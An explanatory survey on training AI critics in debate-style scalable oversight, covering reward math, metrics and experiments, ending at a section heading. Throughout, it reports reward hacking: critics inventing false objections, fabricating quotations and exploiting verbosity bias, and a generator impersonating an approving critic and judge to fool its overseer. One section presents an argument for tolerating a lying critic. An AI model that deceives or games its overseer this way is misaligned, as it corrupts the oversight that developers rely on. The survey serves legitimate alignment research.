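# Rewarding AI Critics Without Encouraging False Objections, and What Happens When the Overseer Is Biased

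## Critics, overseers and false objections

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that does a task better than whoever has to check its work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to provide reliable supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays effective after models reach roughly human-level performance. Supervision becomes difficult well before that point, because few people can spot every bug in a large codebase or every factual error in a long essay. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (OpenAI, 2022) warns that a model trained on human judgments may learn to produce work that looks good to people but contains errors they systematically miss.

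One remedy is to have a second model look for flaws. A *generator* produces an output, such as a program or a summary. A *critic* reads it and raises *objections*, which are claims that a particular flaw exists. An *overseer*, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the output and the objections and gives a verdict. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues argued in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that this should help because verifying a bug in code is easier than finding it.

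In reinforcement learning, the verdict then becomes a number, the reward. The generator produces many outputs, each one earns a reward, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what earned a high reward and less of what did not. A developer can train the critic in the same way, but has to decide what to reward. The obvious choice, rewarding the critic whenever the overseer rejects the output, is risky because a convincing objection to a correct output earns as much as an accurate objection to a flawed one. Researchers have studied that risk on tasks ranging from competitive programming to the word game CodeNames.

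### The four cases

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers, and 0 if the list is empty. The generator answers:

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

A critic could validly object that the function crashes on an empty list, because it divides by a length of zero. A critic could also object that the function returns 1 for the list [1, 2], because dividing one whole number by another discards the remainder. This is a *false objection*, a claim about a flaw that does not exist, because the slash gives 1.5 in current versions of Python. It still sounds plausible because the slash did discard the remainder in Python 2, and an overseer who half remembers this may believe it. An *irrelevant objection* is a true claim that does not make the output wrong, such as "the function has no comments".

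If the generator then fixes the bug by adding `if numbers else 0` to the end of the second line, the function is correct, but the objection about the remainder is just as plausible as before.

| | Overseer upholds an objection and rejects the output | Overseer dismisses the objections and accepts the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output flawed | Right verdict: bad work earns nothing | Wrong verdict: bad work earns a reward |
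| Output correct | Wrong verdict: good work earns nothing | Right verdict: good work earns a reward |

In the top left cell, the verdict can be right for the wrong reason. If the overseer rejects the original, buggy function because of the remainder, the generator gets the right reward, but a critic rewarded according to the verdict is rewarded for a made-up objection.

"False positive" can mean opposite things in this field. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use it for cases where the overseer endorses a wrong answer. When researchers measure the critic, it usually means that the critic objected to a correct output.

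### What each error costs in training

Accepting a flawed output rewards the generator for bad work, and training then produces more of it. Elasky and colleagues consider this a worse error than upholding a false objection, because it teaches the generator that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas the latter only withholds a reward for good work.

Research on automatic checkers (answer keys, unit tests, model judges) supplies some numbers, because a checker's verdict plays the same part in training as an overseer's. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much error a training run can absorb. Their analysis concerns GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method that samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one against the rest. Let TPR be the probability that the overseer accepts a correct answer and FPR the probability that it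 accepts a wrong one. If p is the share of wrong answers among the generator's outputs, then p changes over training at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p² (1 − p)², with J = TPR − FPR

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With J above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero the generator drifts, and below zero wrong answers take over. An overseer who accepts 70% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones is, by this account, good enough to train on, only slow. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python code on rewards they had deliberately corrupted, its accuracy rose or fell with the sign of J, as the formula predicts.

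However, the two errors are not quite interchangeable. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, compare two of those training runs, both with J at 0.3. The model scored 20.8 with clean rewards, 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct code, and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong code. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its average over six benchmarks under GRPO was 48.4 with clean rewards, 47.8 with 10% noise that rejects correct answers, and 46.8 with 10% noise that accepts wrong ones. The gaps are small, but in both comparisons accepting wrong answers was the worse error, in agreement with Elasky and colleagues.

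All of this assumes that errors are random, but there is little reason to expect false objections to be. A critic rewarded for them will raise them where an overseer is most likely to believe them. GRPO also does more than withhold a reward from the program the overseer wrongly rejects. Suppose the generator writes four correct programs for one prompt and the overseer upholds a false objection to one of them. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so each accepted program scores about +0.58 and the rejected one about −1.73. Training therefore pushes the generator away from a correct program more strongly than it pushes toward any one of the others.

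If the critic objected to that program because it used an unusual algorithm, the generator learns to avoid unusual algorithms. Timidity here means producing work that gives a critic little to object to, whether or not it is the best work available. Models do adapt to wrongful rejections in this way. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that began answering in Chinese after a checker rejected answers in English.

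There is little direct evidence that false objections make a generator timid, and the nearest results concern other pressures. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model in training learned to reply "I don't know" much faster than it learned to answer correctly. Its rate of fabricated claims dropped steeply in the first 40 steps, while its accuracy barely changed. *RLNVR* (2025) reports anecdotally that a model faced so many simultaneous penalties that echoing its prompt became the safest option. *ReCrit* (2026) deals with a faster effect, in which a model answers a scientific question correctly and then, in the same conversation, switches to a wrong answer after a critic challenges it.

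### Reward hacking

A model engages in *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. This can happen because reinforcement learning optimizes whatever the overseer rewards, which only approximates what the designers want. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a typical example, in which a reward model (a model that scores outputs in place of a human) placed a long, step-by-step response full of mathematics in the 99.8th percentile although the answer was wrong.

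A weakness in the overseer does much more damage when the model can find it and trigger it at will. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model discovered this, and its true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

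Critics can also hack their rewards. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) first rewarded a model for recall, meaning how much of the human critiques its own critiques covered. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse as its training reward rose. Adding precision to the reward worked for longer, but the model eventually began repeating identical critiques. Rewarding factual accuracy does not fully prevent hacking either. A model in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) earned that reward by padding its answers with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. A critic can do the same with objections that are true but irrelevant.

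### Measuring a critic

Suppose 80 of 100 outputs are flawed and 20 are correct. One critic objects to every output, while a more selective critic objects to 64 of the flawed outputs and 4 of the correct ones.

| | Objects to everything | Selective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0 | 0.51 |

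Accuracy, the share of all outputs that a critic classifies correctly, is 80% for both critics. The indiscriminate critic scores this high only because 80 of the 100 outputs in the test set are flawed. If 20 were flawed and 80 correct, a critic that never objected would also score 80%.

*Precision* is the share of objections that were to flawed outputs, which is 64 out of 68 for the selective critic. *Recall* is the share of flawed outputs that drew an objection, 64 out of 80. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). *Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for flawed outputs and correct outputs. The selective critic scores 0.86 on the flawed outputs and 0.62 on the correct ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.74. The indiscriminate critic scores 0.89 on the flawed outputs but 0 on the correct ones, because it never recognised any of them as correct.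 Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because accuracy would reward a judge that defaults to one verdict.

The *Matthews correlation coefficient* uses all four counts at once. Write TP for flawed outputs that drew an objection, FN for flawed outputs that drew none, FP for correct outputs that drew an objection and TN for correct outputs that drew none. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

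The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the objections carry no information about which outputs are flawed. The selective critic scores (64 × 16 − 4 × 16) / √(68 × 80 × 20 × 32), or about 0.51. For a critic that objects to everything, the formula gives 0/0, which is treated as 0 by convention.

During training, an overseer who deferred to the indiscriminate critic would reject correct and flawed outputs alike, so J would be 0 and the generator would learn nothing, even though the critic is 80% accurate. With the selective critic, J would be 0.6. When applied to whole outputs, none of these measures shows whether the critic named the real flaw, so the false objection to the buggy averaging function would count as a success.

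### Origins in debate and self-critique

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents against each other in a zero-sum game before a human judge. Each agent states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues presented as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. They also recognised that objections can be faulty. In their example, one agent recommends a holiday in Bali, the other objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and the first replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Debate lets an agent answer a bad objection, but if a critic speaks once and nobody replies, the overseer has to judge the objection without hearing an answer.

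To study any such scheme, researchers need a way to tell when the overseer is wrong. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested *sandwiching*, in which ordinary people supervise a model that does better than they do on a task but worse than experts. They get no expert help, and experts grade the result only at the end. Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version that used multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of experts. People who could chat with an unreliable assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

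Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to imitate human critiques of summaries, then asked people to find as many flaws in summaries as they could. People given eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than people given none. When a summary's writer had deliberately planted a subtle flaw, readers with critiques found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without them.

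More objections need not mean more valid ones, so the researchers had the writers of the misleading summaries judge each objection. They considered about the same share valid with assistance (71%) as without (73%). Because assisted readers raised more objections overall, valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. The models were also better at recognising flawed summaries than at stating what was wrong with them, and this gap did not close as models grew, though it was reversed on two of the four synthetic tasks, addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues conceded that a misleading critique of a good output may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one. They thought their model was unlikely to write critiques that no human would have written, because they had not used reinforcement learning,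 which OpenAI later applied to its code critic CriticGPT.

Elasky and colleagues used much stronger models. A critic agreed or disagreed with a proposed answer to a programming or logic problem before a weaker model, the overseer, gave its verdict. In three of five model pairings, this raised the overseer's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with letting only the generator argue for its answer, mostly because the overseer accepted fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal changed almost nothing. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the overseer at classifying answers, and the overseer did less of its own checking after seeing the critic's response. When critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong answers and invented few flaws. But these were off-the-shelf models that were free to agree or disagree, and they had not been trained with a reward for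 getting answers rejected.

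## Paying the critic to convince the overseer

The simplest way to reward a critic is to give it whatever reward the generator loses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model acts as the overseer.) A generator solves a maths problem, a critic writes one objection, and an overseer reads both and votes eight times, independently, on whether the final answer is correct. If r is the share of votes that accept the answer, the generator gets r and the critic gets 1 − r. For example, if six of the eight votes accept the answer, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

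This is a constant-sum game, because the two rewards always add up to 1. Subtracting 1/2 from each reward would turn it into the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed, without changing either player's incentives.

### What the critic earns

If p is again the share of wrong answers, and TPR and FPR the overseer's acceptance rates for correct and wrong ones, the critic's average reward is

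p (1 − FPR) + (1 − p)(1 − TPR)

The first term comes from wrong answers, which the overseer should reject, and the second comes from correct answers, where every rejection is a mistake. When the answer is correct, the critic's reward therefore equals the overseer's error rate, and the critic can raise it only by misleading the overseer. Admitting that the solution is fine would usually lower the critic's reward.

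This matters more as the generator improves. When an answer is correct, the critic can earn a reward only if the overseer makes a mistake. That is the case on half of the critic's turns when half the generator's answers are wrong, and on three quarters of them when only a quarter are wrong.

The generator's training depends on J, which is TPR minus FPR. A valid objection to a wrong answer raises J by lowering FPR. A false objection to a correct answer, if the overseer upholds it, lowers J by lowering TPR, yet the critic receives the same reward as for a valid one.

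Training can reinforce a false objection even if it rarely convinces anyone. Suppose the model writes eight critiques of the same correct solution. Seven concede and earn nothing, while the eighth raises a false objection that sways one vote in eight and earns 0.125. Under GRPO, the false objection then scores about +2.6 and each concession about −0.4. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the objection would score the same if it swayed all eight votes. Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm that may scale rewards differently, but any method that favours higher rewards would favour the false objection here.

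### The case for letting the critic lie

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, two of the researchers, defend this arrangement in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They point out that after training, the developer discards everything in the exchange except the generator's first answer. The critic exists to make the training signal accurate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible regardless of the truth, and they accept that it may lie as long as the generator ends up giving correct answers.

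In symbols, let S(a, c) be the share of votes for answer a after objection c. The critic looks for the objection that makes S as low as possible, so the generator does best with the answer that maximises

min over c of S(a, c)

This is the answer that holds up best against the most damaging possible objection. If the generator faced only weak objections, its subtler mistakes could go unpenalized.

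The argument holds even if the overseer is wrong most of the time, provided that correct answers survive hostile objections more often than wrong ones do. Suppose that without a critic, an overseer accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.3. With a ruthless critic, it accepts 50% and 10%. The overseer now rejects half of all correct answers, but J has risen to 0.4, so the rewards separate good work from bad more clearly. If false objections were as convincing as valid ones, however, both rates might fall to 10%. J would then be 0 and the generator would learn nothing. The argument therefore depends on discrimination, the overseer's ability to uphold valid objections more often than false ones.

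Both players also have to try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton concede that two models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the overseer. The constant-sum reward discourages this during training, because a player that raises the other's reward lowers its own by the same amount.

The claim that the critic's honesty hardly matters has a weakness. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope debate will prevent a model that gets away with cheating in training from becoming more likely to cheat in general. But in their experiment a single model plays both roles, so rewarding the critic for bluffing also trains the weights that the developer later deploys as a generator. It is not yet known whether the bluffing carries over to the generator, and Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate on deception and scheming to future work.

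### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues wanted to imitate a future in which each generation of models supervises the training of the next. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both generator and critic, with different prompts. The overseer was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students. The overseer could solve about 66% of them on its own. The generator started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

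The generator and critic could each reason at length in private before writing a response that the other player and the overseer could see. The researchers prompted the overseer to ignore persuasive language and warned it that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions. In the main experiment, they used an answer key only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they trained one generator on the overseer's votes without a critic and another directly on the answer key.

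| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
| --- | --- |
| Overseer's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Overseer's votes after a critic's objection | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the overseer's votes alone and training on the answer key. These figures pool three runs without a critic and four with one, except for the last row, which comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that the critic raised peak accuracy, but they warn that the estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

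The gain of two percentage points is modest, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, accuracy declined while the generator's reward kept rising, the usual sign of reward hacking. The Matthews correlation between the overseer's verdicts and the answer key fell steadily. With a critic, the correlation took much longer to decline and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training, and could easily train a generator without a critic past its 72.6% peak. The critic slowed training, partly because only about half of each batch went to training the generator to solve problems and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the game stable.

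One of the problems shows what the generator learned when nobody objected. A boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime, and the generator had to count the possible typing orders after lunch. It answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are still in the pile. This assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first. But the secretary might have typed it already, or the boss might deliver it later in the afternoon. After the solution, the generator added many lines in which an imaginary critic found no flaws and an imaginary judge approved every step, and the real overseer accepted the answer.

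This impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Over the same period, the overseer's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The generator that faced a critic did not pick up these habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty.

### What the critic learned

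Kenton and colleagues gave the critic one of two prompts, neither of which asked for false objections. The "Honest Broker" prompt told it to put the truth before winning, confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. The "Incentive-Aligned" prompt asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If the critic could not find an error, it was to tell the overseer which part most needed checking, without suggesting that the solution was correct.

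The choice of prompt made no difference in the end. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which convinced the overseer, and to quibble over the wording of the problem, such as whether numbers had to be real or could be complex. A skipped step may be a real gap in the reasoning, but the overseer was supposed to judge only the final answer, so the objection is irrelevant when that answer is correct. The quibbles occasionally won a few votes but seldom a majority. They still earned some reward because the eight votes were averaged, whereas a simple majority verdict would usually have given them none.

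The overseer often resisted the critic's false objections. In one problem, three logarithmic expressions in x had to form a geometric sequence. The generator correctly found that x could be 64 or 1/4, and it ruled out x = 1 because that would make the first term zero. The critic claimed that ruling out x = 1 contradicted the rest of the solution and that other values of x might exist. The overseer worked through the algebra, found no contradiction and accepted the answer. Another solution placed the minimum of an expression at a value that the variables could never reach. The critic identified this error in a few sentences, and the overseer rejected the answer.

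The researchers matched generators and critics from slightly earlier and later points in the same run to see how long each kept learning. The generator seemed to improve for roughly the first 40% of training, and the critic for only the first 25%. That run limited the critic to 100 words.

### Word limits

In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won on almost every problem. Its objections grew much longer. Like many language models used as judges, the overseer had a *verbosity bias*, meaning it tended to find longer arguments more convincing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the generator's accuracy collapsed. Because the overseer rejected nearly everything, J would have been close to 0.

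A further experiment suggests why a critic would learn such a trick before it learned to find flaws well. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, learning to convince the overseer carried over to unseen problems more easily than learning to solve them did. They suggest that a weakness in the overseer may be much the same across problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. Similarly, a critic can sway the overseer against any solution by writing at great length, but it has to find each real flaw separately.

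The critic also has the advantage of moving second. It can tailor its objection to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will withstand any objection. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see some merit in this because it forces the generator to be overwhelmingly convincing from the start, but they admit that the critic's tactics do not inspire confidence.

To remedy this, the researchers limited the critic's visible response to 50, 100 or 150 words. They stated the limit in the prompt and subtracted a penalty that grew the further the critic exceeded it. Neither the critic's private reasoning nor the generator's solution had a word limit. Training stayed stable under all three limits and reached similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, but the generator's accuracy did not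 fall.

The limits took away the critic's easiest exploit but gave it no reason to be honest. In addition, 150 words may not be enough to explain a subtle error to an overseer that could not have found it alone. Persuading this overseer of the truth was difficult in any case. When Kenton and colleagues used known answers to reward a critic for doing so, it improved only slowly. They conclude that hacking the overseer is probably the default result of training with debate unless something restrains the players. A developer could notice the crudest form of this without an answer key, since a critic that wins on almost every problem is either facing a generator that is almost always wrong or fooling the overseer. It would be harder to spot a critic that wins only slightly too often.

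### Weaker overseers and rebuttals

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the overseer by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. It could then hardly solve a problem itself and had to rely on what the players wrote. The critic responded by bluffing, and the overseer was easily swayed. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question, and put its accusations in bold or capitals. Its valid objections were mostly about copying errors.

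Even so, the generator did better with this critic than with no critic, and better still when it could write a rebuttal before the overseer voted. Training with the weakened overseer and rebuttals produced a generator nearly as accurate as training with the normal overseer and no rebuttals. In one case, the critic vaguely urged the overseer to examine a derivative in a correct solution. The generator replied that the derivative was standard and showed what followed from it, and the overseer accepted the answer. However, the generator also learned to write in capitals and accuse the critic of bad faith.

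In preliminary runs with the normal overseer, rebuttals brought no advantage. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that further rounds changed almost nothing for models without debate training. Debate may also not help if the overseer is too weak, since Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat hearing a single side only when the overseer was above a capability threshold.

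Kenton and colleagues tested the case for tolerating lies most directly by telling both players to mislead the weakened overseer. They told the generator to give a convincing wrong answer, and the critic to defend wrong answers and invent errors in correct ones. The reward opposed the generator's instructions, and during training the generator learned to ignore them and solve the problems properly. But the reward did not oppose the critic's instructions to attack correct answers, and the critic kept fabricating arithmetic errors throughout training. This made the overseer's verdicts worse, yet the generator's peak accuracy was roughly the same as in debate with the ordinary prompts. At least on these problems, a generator could learn from an overseer whom the critic regularly deceived.

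### An overseer that got worse during training

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic misled the overseer with spurious critiques even as the generator became more accurate. Wells and colleagues also used competition maths, with the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct as both generator and critic, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as overseer. In the longer version of their protocol, the critic objected, the generator replied, and the critic had the last word.

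After about 50 training steps, the overseer's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to denounce every solution as incomplete or unproven, in harsh, emotive language. It also learned to call the solution correct in its first turn and then declare it wrong in its second, when the generator could no longer answer. When Wells and colleagues used Qwen as the overseer too, the same thing happened, but more slowly and less severely.

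The generator's accuracy rose throughout. With the Llama overseer, it ended up between that of a generator trained without a critic and that of one trained on the answer key. This fits the earlier arithmetic, where an overseer can reject most correct answers and still teach the generator something if it rejects wrong answers at a higher rate. The evidence is thin, though, because the published results come from a single random seed and the researchers had spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic.

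Wells and colleagues blame their overseer's deterioration on two features of their game. The critic is rewarded only when the overseer rejects the solution, not for honesty, and it speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic heavily if the generator can show that an objection is spurious, or having both players make their final statements at the same time. But these two features alone cannot explain why their overseer deteriorated and Google DeepMind's largely did not, because Google DeepMind's main experiment had both.

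Kenton and colleagues point instead to how easy the task was for Qwen. Before training, it could already solve most of the problems and judge solutions to them, which they think is why Wells and colleagues capped its reasoning at 768 tokens (fragments of words). An easy task could encourage spurious critiques because, under the reward formula, if most solutions are correct from the start, most of the critic's turns can earn a reward only when the overseer makes a mistake. But Google DeepMind's generator was also right about three times in four at its peak, so the ease of the task is unlikely to fully explain the spurious critiques.

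Length may also be part of the explanation. A cap of 768 tokens leaves room for a critique of roughly 500 words, several times the longest that Google DeepMind allowed in its main runs, and Google DeepMind's own critic came to dominate when it could write at length. The overseer's strength probably matters too, since in both experiments the critic relied more on bluster when the overseer was weaker. Neither group isolated the effects of length, difficulty and overseer strength. Still, the two critics behaved more alike than the headline results suggest, since both stopped conceding and started using emphatic language.

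### Selecting objections instead of training a critic

The generator and the critic change together during training, so it is hard to tell how much a better critic contributes. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, separated the two by imitating training with selection. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each critique. An overseer, usually the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, then answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the exchange's score.

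The group used *best-of-n* selection, which means drawing n items at random and keeping the one with the best score. If N solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), and the draws are made with replacement, the solution of rank k wins with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above k, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution is selected about 18% of the time instead of 2%, so a larger n represents more training. The critic uses the same formula with the ranking reversed, because its objective is a low score.

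The selection is nested. Arcadia Alignment first worked out the score that each solution could expect once the critic had selected its objection, then used those scores to select among the solutions, and finally checked how often the selected solution was correct. An invented example with two solutions and three critiques of each shows how this works:

| | Score without a critic | Scores after three critiques | Average | Lowest |
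| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct solution | 0.80 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Wrong solution | 0.85 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, selection favours the wrong solution. An ordinary critic, whose effect is the average of the three critiques, is enough to reverse this. A critic that always picks the most damaging critique widens the margin but does not change which solution wins. If one false objection lowered the correct solution's score to 0.05, the correct solution would still have the higher average (0.52 against 0.47), but it would also have the lowest single score, so the wrong solution would win under the critic that picks the most damaging critique.

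The main experiments used 28 problems from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (formal proofs in the language Lean). Arcadia Alignment chose problems that Sonnet solved no more than 60% of the time. When the overseer judged programs without a critic, stronger selection made the chosen programs more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed this, and it also countered the hacking of the overseer on the Lean proofs. A rebuttal helped further on programs and puzzles but did harm on proofs. On programs and puzzles, the benefit was greater than that of letting the generator write more before answering, while on proofs the extra writing worked better.

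Optimising the critic, by contrast, made almost no difference on average. The generator, after choosing among 10 or 20 solutions, may not yet have begun to exploit the ordinary critic, which would leave a stronger critic little to correct. Noise could also have hidden a small benefit, because the harder the critic selects, the fewer critiques the result depends on, and the experiment had few problems to average over. Arcadia Alignment therefore leaves open whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

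The effect also varied by problem. On five of the ten programming tasks, a stronger critic helped because it was more likely to work out a specific input on which the program would fail. On a sixth, it hurt because no critique identified such an input, leaving only plausible-sounding complaints to select from.

One of the successes is less reassuring because the critic was right that the generator's formula was wrong but miscalculated the correct answer. The task was to find how many moves a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The generator had guessed a formula that gives 6 for two arms of length 1. The critic said the answer was 4, and the overseer's probability of accepting the program fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one move to reach the first tip, one to return to the centre and an average of three more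 to reach the other tip. An overseer that has to answer in one word cannot do much checking, although letting it reason first changed little in Arcadia Alignment's results, except that the generator became more accurate when there was no critic.

In a follow-up comment, the group distinguished between averaging extra critiques, which gives a steadier estimate of how well a solution stands up to criticism, and searching them for the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, but searching had very little, except on programming tasks with a rebuttal. The "unoptimised" critic in the study was therefore stronger than it sounds, because each solution's score reflected 50 different critiques, whereas a generator in the Google DeepMind experiment faced a single objection at a time.

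The two studies seem to disagree about whether a critic needs to train alongside the generator. In Arcadia Alignment's study, a critic that never improved provided nearly all of the benefit. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not train alongside the generator were no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. The number of attempts the generator gets may explain the difference. Choosing the best of 20 solutions gives it little chance to find what a fixed critic always misses, while a long training run gives it thousands of chances. Selection also happens separately for each problem, so it cannot reproduce the trained models' most successful habits, such as impersonating the judge or objecting at great length, which work on almost any problem.

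## Penalties for false objections and rewards from known answers

A critic that is rewarded only when the overseer rejects the output loses nothing if a false objection fails. Wells and colleagues suggested penalising false objections heavily. The critic still gains from making them if the penalty is too small, but a penalty that is too large also discourages valid objections. If the overseer is easy enough to fool, no penalty avoids both problems.

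### How large the penalty should be

Suppose the critic earns 1 if the overseer upholds its objection, loses λ if the overseer rejects it, and gets 0 for staying silent. Suppose also that the overseer never makes a mistake. If the critic puts the probability that its objection is valid at q, objecting earns on average

q − λ(1 − q)

Objecting beats silence when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ at 1, the critic should object when it is more than 50% confident, and with λ at 4, when it is more than 80% confident. With λ at 0, objecting never does worse than silence. The critic trained by Kenton and colleagues had a similar incentive and stopped conceding.

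Real overseers do make mistakes. Let t be the probability that the overseer upholds a valid objection and f the probability that it upholds a false one, counting irrelevant objections as false. A valid objection earns more than silence if t − λ(1 − t) is above 0, and a false one earns less if f − λ(1 − f) is below 0. Both conditions hold when

f/(1 − f) < λ < t/(1 − t)

If λ is below the lower limit, the critic gains by raising false objections. If λ is above the upper limit, even a critic certain that it has found a real flaw does better by staying silent. Since x/(1 − x) grows with x, a suitable λ exists only if t exceeds f. The penalty therefore depends on the overseer's ability to tell real objections from false ones and cannot replace it.

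With t at 0.8 and f at 0.3, λ can lie anywhere between 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and 0.8/0.2, or 4. The choice within that range still matters, because a critic is rarely certain. Its objection succeeds with probability qt + (1 − q)f, so objecting pays when

q > (λ/(1 + λ) − f) / (t − f)

| λ | Confidence needed with a perfect overseer | Confidence needed with t = 0.8 and f = 0.3 | False objections to choose from before bluffing pays |
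| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 33% | 7% | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 2 |
| 2 | 67% | 73% | 4 |
| 3 | 75% | 90% | 4 |

The overseer's mistakes make the critic object more often when the penalty is small, since a bad objection may succeed, and less often when the penalty is large, since a good objection may fail.

### Choosing the most convincing false objection

The last column of the table assumes the critic chooses which false objection to raise. The overseer believes an average false objection with probability f = 0.3, but training favours the more convincing ones. Suppose the critic can think of five false objections to a correct output and can tell which one the overseer is most likely to believe. If the overseer's reactions to them are independent, the critic fails only when the overseer would reject all five, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. This raises the lower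 limit on λ to about 4.9, which is above the upper limit of 4, so no penalty satisfies both limits. With λ at 1, a choice of two false objections is enough to make bluffing worthwhile, because 1 − 0.7² is 0.51.

Searching can also help a critic that has a real flaw to report. If it could choose among five independent valid objections, t would rise to 0.9997 and the upper limit to more than 3,000. Even two would raise the upper limit to 24, so there would again be a range of workable penalties. The penalty therefore depends on whether searching helps valid objections as much as false ones. A program that fails on one unusual input offers few valid objections, although the critic can explain the same flaw in several ways. The critic can invent many more objections to a correct program.

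The assumption of independence is generous, because an overseer that detects one invented arithmetic error will probably detect the next. Arcadia Alignment found that selecting harder among critiques made little difference on average, which suggests that real searches gain less than this calculation implies, or that they help valid objections about as much as false ones.

A critic that can raise all five objections at once, and needs the overseer to uphold only one, does not even need to predict which one will work. The developer can prevent this by scoring each objection separately. With λ at 1, each additional false objection then lowers the critic's reward by 0.4 on average.

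The value of f can also change during training. A developer who measured it at 0.3 and set λ to 1 would reward bluffs once f passed 0.5. The developer therefore has to keep measuring t and f on the current critic's objections.

### Silence and the size of the penalty

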